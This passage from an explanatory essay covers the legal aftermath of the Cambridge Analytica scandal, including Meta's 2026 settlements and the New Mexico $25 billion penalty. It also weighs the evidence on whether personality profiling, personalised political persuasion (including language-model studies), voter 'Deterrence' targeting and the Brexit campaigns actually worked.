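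Most of the others settled in August 2026, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to end claims by states and territories that its products harmed children. The same agreement included about $459.3 million for 46 states and two territories to settle their claims over Cambridge Analytica. ComplexDiscovery reported that a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, approved the agreement on 26 August, and that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability.

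The states gave up a great deal for this money, which averages less than $10 million per state. They released Meta from every claim related to Cambridge Analytica, including any based on facts they did not yet know. Kint objected that lawsuits had produced much of what the public learned after 2018, including the audit report, and that the states had now agreed to stop looking. Settlements normally release unknown claims, because a defendant has little reason to pay if the same plaintiff can sue again. But eight years of litigation had repeatedly turned up new documents, so the states had good reason to think there were more to find.

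### New Mexico

New Mexico did not join them. Its attorney general had sued in 2021, and the state sought to protect that case when the users' $725 million settlement came up for approval. It told the court that its suit arose from "substantially the same facts and circumstances", as Fortune (2023) reported, and pointed out that the agreement did not directly refer to the state's claims.

The case began with Cambridge Analytica, but the state alleged more broadly that Meta had lied to Facebook's users about who could get their data and how the company dealt with hate speech and misinformation. On 25 September 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that 26 of the 29 statements at issue were misleading. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reported that the jury considered all 26 wilful, and that they included statements about the investigation of app developers that followed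 the scandal.

State law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the maximum total depended on how the jury counted violations. Reuters's *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) explains that the jury multiplied the 26 statements by the number of people in New Mexico who might have seen them. This gave 43,899,720 violations, or about 1.7 million per statement. New Mexico had 1.4 million active Facebook users and 2.1 million inhabitants in 2020. The jury also found five violations of a separate rule against unconscionable practices, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026).

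The maximum penalty was therefore

43,899,720 × $5,000 = $219,498,600,000

The state asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta said the penalty should be no more than $3.45 billion. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ruled that the law would justify the full penalty of $219.5 billion, but reduced it to $25 billion. That is about $570 for each violation and nearly $18,000 for each active user in the state. It is about four times the total Meta had agreed to pay the FTC, the SEC, California, the 48 other states and territories, and the users.

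Mathew's findings are the harshest that any court has made about Facebook's conduct. The statements ran from 2010 to 2021, and many came from Zuckerberg and Sandberg. He found that Facebook continued to make privacy promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. Hendricks (2026) reported in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the judge also quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg discussed giving users a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it".

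The judge also examined the audit that Zuckerberg had promised Congress. Facebook had said it would tell users when apps misused their data, but out of thousands of apps, it notified users about two. Apps linked to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million people in New Mexico, more than half the population. This is the clearest evidence that Facebook broke a promise it made because of the scandal, regardless of what Cambridge Analytica did with the data.

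Meta's lawyers told the jury that the state's evidence was out of date and that the state had found only one other data breach in five years of gathering material. They argued against the penalty on the grounds that the state had never shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. They also said a penalty that large would violate the state and federal constitutions, which both forbid excessive fines. C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, called the case an attempt "to impose a tax on speech" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for violating consumer protection* (2026). He said Meta would appeal and expected to win.

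Several law professors told Reuters that Meta had a good chance of getting the penalty reduced. Peter Ormerod of Villanova University thought the method of counting violations was the weakest part of the judgment, because it required no proof that a particular person had seen a statement. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University suspected double counting and asked how many times the same company could dupe one person. But Daryl Lim of Penn State noted that size alone would not overturn the penalty, since the law expressly allows one for every wilful violation. The criticisms concern how the penalty was calculated, so an appeal court could accept all of them and still uphold the finding that Meta misled people.

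Raúl Torrez, the attorney general, expects an appeal to take three or four years. Interest of 15 per cent a year, or about $10.3 million a day, would add at least $11 billion in that time if the penalty survived. Under the state's constitution, the money would go to building schools and other capital projects. Mathew has not yet decided whether to impose an independent monitor on Meta, as the state wants.

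### The dispute over what the penalties punished

The jury decided whether Meta's own statements were misleading, and some of those statements were about hate speech and misinformation, which were unrelated to Kogan's app. News reports nevertheless often presented the $25 billion as a punishment for the Cambridge Analytica affair. ABC News, for example, wrote that jurors had found Meta liable over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data for targeted political advertising.

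Emma Briant, a researcher at the University of Notre Dame who helped uncover the scandal, considers this a serious gap. In *Meta’s $25B Fine Left Out Accountability for Harm From the Cambridge Analytica*, Briant (2026) argues that the penalty was for deceiving users about privacy and about Facebook's response to Cambridge Analytica, not for the harm that followed from how the firm used the data. She thinks Meta has largely escaped responsibility for the political use of the data and is now trying to prevent further scrutiny of it. Mathew himself wrote that the harm in the case was "difficult to overstate".

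Briant's description of the penalties is accurate well beyond New Mexico. The ICO fined Facebook over consent and security, the FTC over broken privacy promises, and the SEC over what it told investors. Even the FTC's order against Cambridge Analytica concerned deceiving people to obtain their data, not how the firm used that data in an election. Nix's ban came closest to addressing election conduct, since it covered offers to discourage voting, but he was banned for what his companies had advertised to clients.

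It is less clear whether this amounts to a failure. Meta supplied the data, but Cambridge Analytica ran the campaigns and was bankrupt before any of these cases ended. Consumer protection law is also much better suited to claims about deception than to claims about elections. A regulator can use a company's own documents to prove that a statement was false, but to punish harm to voters, it would have to show that the profiles changed what somebody did.

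## Did the profiling work, and which of the story's claims have held up?

Proving that Cambridge Analytica's profiles changed an election would require evidence that the personality scores were accurate, that matching messages to personality persuades voters, and that the firm made a difference to Trump's victory or to Brexit. Each claim needs a separate test, because a firm could score people accurately and still fail to persuade them, or persuade some voters without changing the result.

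### How accurate were the scores?

Researchers usually judge a personality model by the correlation between its predictions and people's questionnaire scores. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The 2013 paper by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, whose method Kogan adapted, reported correlations for predictions from Likes. In *Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses*, Cutler and Kulis (2018) made predictions from the words in people's posts. They used data from 84,451 users in Stillwell's myPersonality collection and tested the model on people it had not been trained on.

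| Trait | Correlation, from Likes | Correlation, from posts | Variation explained, from posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.41 | 17% |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.38 | 14% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.35 | 12% |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 | 0.32 | 10% |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9% |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the model accounts for, so at a correlation of 0.3 the model accounts for 9 per cent. Its typical error is only about 5 per cent smaller than if it had given everyone the average score.

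That is poor for judging one person but may be of some use for choosing a large audience. If scores follow a bell curve, about 60 per cent of the people such a model places in the upper half for a trait belong there, compared with 50 per cent by chance. An advertiser buying a million views might pay for that advantage.

Kogan's own scores seem to have been no better. He told MPs that GSR had got all five traits right for about 1 per cent of people and all five wrong for about 6 per cent. If errors on the five traits were independent, GSR would have got each trait right about four times in ten. Kogan wrote that the scores were more accurate than random guesses but less accurate than assuming that everyone was average on everything.

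A model can rank people slightly better than chance and still make large errors if its predictions vary too widely for how weakly they track the truth. Suppose its predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with people's real scores but are spread as widely as those scores. Their average squared error is then 1 + 1 − (2 × 0.3) = 1.4 times the error from giving everyone the average.

Kogan called the idea that the data was accurate "scientifically ridiculous" in his oral evidence, according to Guernsey Press' *Facebook data in Cambridge Analytica row ‘highly inaccurate’, says academic* (2018). He had an obvious interest in saying so, since his conduct looked less serious if the data was harmless. But the published correlations also suggest that the data was inaccurate, and the ICO found that some of SCL's staff privately doubted the reliability of their models. The ICO also concluded that the models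 were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in the training data.

In his May 2018 *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Wylie (2018) argued that anyone who said profiling did not work was contradicting "copious amounts of peer-reviewed literature". He added that Facebook had applied for a patent on inferring personality from its users' activity. The literature supports him if "work" means doing better than chance, but it doesn't support his larger claim that the firm could find people's "mental and emotional vulnerabilities" and exploit them, which would require much better information about individuals.

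Even an accurate score may add nothing to what a campaign already knows. Cambridge Analytica had discussed predicting militarism, an interest in weapons and the armed forces. Cutler and Kulis built a model of it that explained 16.5 per cent of the variation, but the words it relied on most were "xbox" and "man", and Facebook already let advertisers select men who liked video games. Eitan Hersh, a political scientist who studies campaign data, told the Senate committee he doubted that personality estimates would add much to what offline records already showed about how people vote, though he called this his best guess and wanted more data from Facebook.

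### Does matching a message to personality persuade people?

The best-known evidence that matching advertisements to personality works comes from consumer products. In 2017 Sandra Matz, Kosinski, Gideon Nave and Stillwell published three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million Facebook users. In one, they promoted a beauty retailer to women whose Likes suggested they were extraverted or introverted. Some saw an advertisement designed for extraverts, with a woman dancing in a crowd, and others saw a quieter one. Women who saw the version that matched their personality were about 50 per cent more likely to buy something.

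The campaign reached about 3.1 million women but produced only 390 purchases. Kogan (2018), in *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan*, told the Senate that in the only study he knew of personality-matched Facebook advertisements, fewer than one person in 100 clicked, and fewer than five in 100 of those who clicked bought the product. The researchers selected their audiences with Facebook's ordinary advertising tools, so they did not need a stolen database. Kogan said those tools were a far better way to target people by personality than his scores.

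Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more serious objection in 2018. Facebook's software selects which eligible users see an advertisement, favouring those it predicts will respond. The women who saw the matching version were therefore not a random sample, and might have differed from the others in ways that affected their purchases. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, but they could not rule it out without random assignment.

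Buying cosmetics is also a much smaller step than changing a vote. Most people who are likely to vote are committed partisans, and campaigns find it easier to get supporters to the polls than to convert opponents. Experiments with political messages have accordingly found modest effects. Almog Simchon, Matthew Edwards and Stephan Lewandowsky reported in 2024 that people rated political advertisements as slightly more persuasive when the wording suited their personality, and that a language model could produce such wording automatically. The study measured these ratings, not how people voted.

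Researchers have since been able to use language models to test personalisation on a much larger scale. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, sex, education, politics and other basic facts, it was more persuasive than the human debaters 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts it did about as well as a human. This is the best recent evidence for personalisation, but the study tested the use of demographic facts in live debates rather than personality scores in advertisements.

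A far larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, published in Science in December 2025, found much less benefit from personalisation. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale. The conversations covered 707 issues. Personalising the arguments moved opinion by less than one extra point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it to use particular strategies did so by up to 27 per cent. Making many factual claims was the most effective approach, but the models that did this best also made more false claims.

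The conversations did change minds, so computers can persuade people about politics, but knowing the listener accounted for only a small part of the effect. Cambridge Analytica had weaker personality scores than these researchers could have collected and no machine that could argue back, so its personality targeting is unlikely to have moved many votes in 2016.

### What did the Cruz and Trump campaigns use?

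The firm worked for Cruz before it worked for Trump. A Cruz aide and a consultant said the campaign stopped using the psychographic models after they failed to identify likely supporters, and the campaign stopped using the rest of the firm's data after losing the South Carolina primary in February 2016. This is the closest thing to a field test of the models by a paying customer, though disappointed customers may look for someone to blame.

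Trump's aides called the firm's role modest and denied using psychographics. Cambridge Analytica's executives conceded to the New York Times in March 2017, a year before the Observer's main report, that the firm had not used psychographics for Trump. The firm said it had joined too late to update the models it had used for Cruz. Nix later boasted to Channel 4's undercover reporter that the firm had run Trump's whole digital campaign.

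Wylie, in *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Chris Wylie*, told MPs that this made no sense, because personality is as lasting as gender and needs no update. Traits do change slowly, but a campaign would still need to learn which traits went with support for a new candidate. His better argument was that the firm had originally trained all its models, including those predicting party support and turnout, on GSR's data, so the data could have shaped the Trump campaign even if nobody looked at a personality score.

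The ICO's evidence partly supports him. SCL used the data on 30 million people to create scores for partisanship and other attributes, then applied them to everyone in its database. The ICO also found signs that similar models were used with data from the Republican National Committee. It suspected that some of GSR's data, or models based on it, had contributed to the 2016 presidential campaign, but could not determine whether any campaign had used specific data. The denials are therefore credible about personality targeting but much less credible about the data as a whole.

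### The voters marked "Deterrence"

In September 2020 Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues reported for Channel 4 News that they had obtained the database used by Trump's 2016 digital campaign, which covered almost 200 million Americans. Cambridge Analytica staff had worked on the campaign alongside a Republican National Committee team. In 16 contested states, an algorithm had sorted voters into eight audiences, one called "Deterrence". Trump's chief data scientist had publicly described that group as people the campaign hoped would not vote.

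The list included 3.5 million Black Americans, a number far out of proportion to their share of the population. Black people made up 32 per cent of Georgia's population but 61 per cent of its "Deterrence" group. The figures were 22 and 46 per cent in North Carolina, and 5.4 and 17 per cent in Wisconsin.

The campaign called the report "fake news", and an aide who had handled the campaign's data in 2016 said it had not used the material, according to The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020). Brad Parscale, the digital director, had earlier said he was nearly certain that the campaign had not targeted African Americans. But Rabkin and colleagues saw a confidential document in which Cambridge Analytica reported that the campaign had aimed a video at African Americans, spending $55,000 in Georgia alone. The video showed Hillary Clinton, Trump's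 opponent, using the phrase "super predators" about Black youths.

Wylie had told the Senate two years earlier that the firm offered "voter disengagement" in the United States, and that he understood its targets to be African Americans. He had not worked on those projects and had left the firm in 2014, but the database makes his account much more believable. Cadwalladr responded to the report with "We knew it. We said it", in a tweet that The New Civil Rights Movement reproduced. She called the files "hard evidence" that Trump used Facebook to suppress Black votes.

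These records are hard evidence of how the campaign classified voters, and the Georgia document is good evidence that it aimed a negative message at Black voters. Neither shows how many people stayed home as a result. Black turnout fell in 2016 for the first time in 20 years, but Barack Obama was also no longer on the ballot. Many of the advertisements disappeared when the campaign stopped paying for them, and Facebook kept no public archive at the time, so outsiders cannot reconstruct who saw which ones. A campaign could also assign a "Deterrence" label without personality data, using party, race and voting history.

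### Brexit and AggregateIQ

The referendum claims have held up worst. In October 2020 Denham, the ICO's head, wrote to Parliament that she had found no evidence that SCL or Cambridge Analytica took part in the referendum, beyond early enquiries about data from UKIP, the anti-EU party. An annex to the letter mentions a limited analysis of UKIP's membership data for Leave.EU, a pro-Leave campaign group. Denham also concluded that the referendum campaigns could not have used GSR's data, because Kogan had supplied SCL with data on American voters only. SCL and GSR had apparently considered doing the same in Britain in 2014 but did not go ahead.

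AggregateIQ (AIQ), a small Canadian company, worked on the referendum. Four groups, including Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the EU, paid it about £3.5 million in total. AIQ had earlier built Ripon, a campaign software tool, for SCL, and had placed online advertisements for SCL's American clients. Wylie called AIQ a "franchise" of Cambridge Analytica. Motherboard reported that he believed AIQ had used the firm's data on British voters, reasoning that targeting software must have access to a database. Both companies denied it.

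AIQ and SCL worked closely together. Witnesses described AIQ to the ICO as SCL's Canadian branch, and SCL had directly paid Facebook's invoices to AIQ. AIQ said that it was only a software supplier and that it had declined an invitation to become "SCL Canada". Their business relationship is not evidence that they shared data. The ICO found that Vote Leave supplied its own data to AIQ, which used a standard Facebook tool to find "lookalike" audiences, people who resembled those on a client's list. This was ordinary digital marketing and did not require psychological profiles.

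The Leave campaign did break rules, but those rules concerned money and consent. The Electoral Commission found in July 2018 that Vote Leave had exceeded its spending limit by working jointly with a smaller group, BeLeave, whose spending went to AIQ. The Japan Times (2018) reported that Wylie told MPs the referendum might have gone the other way without "cheating". The overspending is well supported, but its effect on the result is a guess, as Wylie conceded with the words "could've been".

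Ian Lucas, a Labour MP until 2019 who had sat on the parliamentary committee investigating the affair, thought the ICO had been too ready to believe AIQ. Facebook had first told the ICO that Vote Leave and BeLeave shared three target audiences. AIQ said a junior employee had made an error and corrected it the next day, and the ICO accepted this. In *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, Lucas (2020) pointed out that Canada's privacy regulator had been much harsher, finding that AIQ lacked adequate consent to pass Vote Leave supporters' information to Facebook. Lucas's criticism of the ICO's inquiry is fair, but it does not connect Cambridge Analytica's data to the referendum.

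### Was the story overblown?

Much of the exaggeration started with Cambridge Analytica's own salesmen. The firm advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this was probably an exaggeration. It listed some of the datasets the firm held in September 2015, and a person who appeared in all of them would have had about 4,100 data points, only ten of them psychographic. At most 30 million people could have appeared in every listed dataset. Wylie also told MPs that the sales figure was misleading, because many of the commercial categories were blank for 95 to 98 per cent of voters.

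The ICO was also unimpressed by the technology. SCL mostly used free, widely available software and tried several standard models to see which predicted best. Denham found no proprietary technology in this work, and wrote that employees were worried about what their leaders were telling the public. Cadwalladr's profile of Wylie had presented the same work as a "psychological warfare tool". The critics are right that the Observer took a sales pitch too seriously, partly because its main source had helped to develop the product.

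Defenders of the story say critics have used the ICO's letter to dismiss far more than it covered. Lucas complained that pro-Brexit figures were treating the letter as a general acquittal, when it was a limited answer to a committee's questions and not the full report the ICO had promised. He argued that the important finding was the use of unlawfully obtained data to help elect Trump, but the ICO only suspected such use. He also wrote that informed inquirers had never alleged a link between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns, but Wylie had alleged one to Lucas's own committee.

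Lucas has a stronger case about the limits of the inquiry. Several senior figures refused to be interviewed, and some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged, so the ICO's failure to trace the data to a particular campaign is weak evidence that no campaign used it. Denham had also warned in 2018 that "we may never know" whether the targeting had influenced anyone's vote, as quoted in the Society for Computers and Law's *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018). She nevertheless concluded that several organisations had compromised people's privacy.

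The claims about Russia also need narrowing. The ICO referred reports that the data may have been accessed from Russia to the National Crime Agency, but it found no additional evidence of Russian involvement on the firm's servers. Wylie alleged that carelessness by Nix and Kogan had given Russian intelligence an opportunity, but he told the Senate that he was not accusing either man of knowingly colluding with Russian agencies.

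Criticism of this evidence is separate from the abuse of Cadwalladr, much of it misogynistic, that the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ) measured on Twitter. Arron Banks, the main funder of Leave.EU, sued her for libel over other statements, about his relations with Russia.

Cadwalladr and Wylie have since turned their attention to AI companies. In 2025 Wylie co-presented *Captured*, an audio series about the industry's growing power. Cadwalladr gave a TED talk that April called *This Is What a Digital Coup Looks Like*, in which she treated the Facebook scandal as an early stage of an alliance between technology executives and political power. She also objected that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on her work and personal data without her consent, and addressed this to its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was speaking at the same event. Her comparison with 2018 is strongest on consent,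 because an objection to taking people's data does not depend on whether the data can be used to change their votes.
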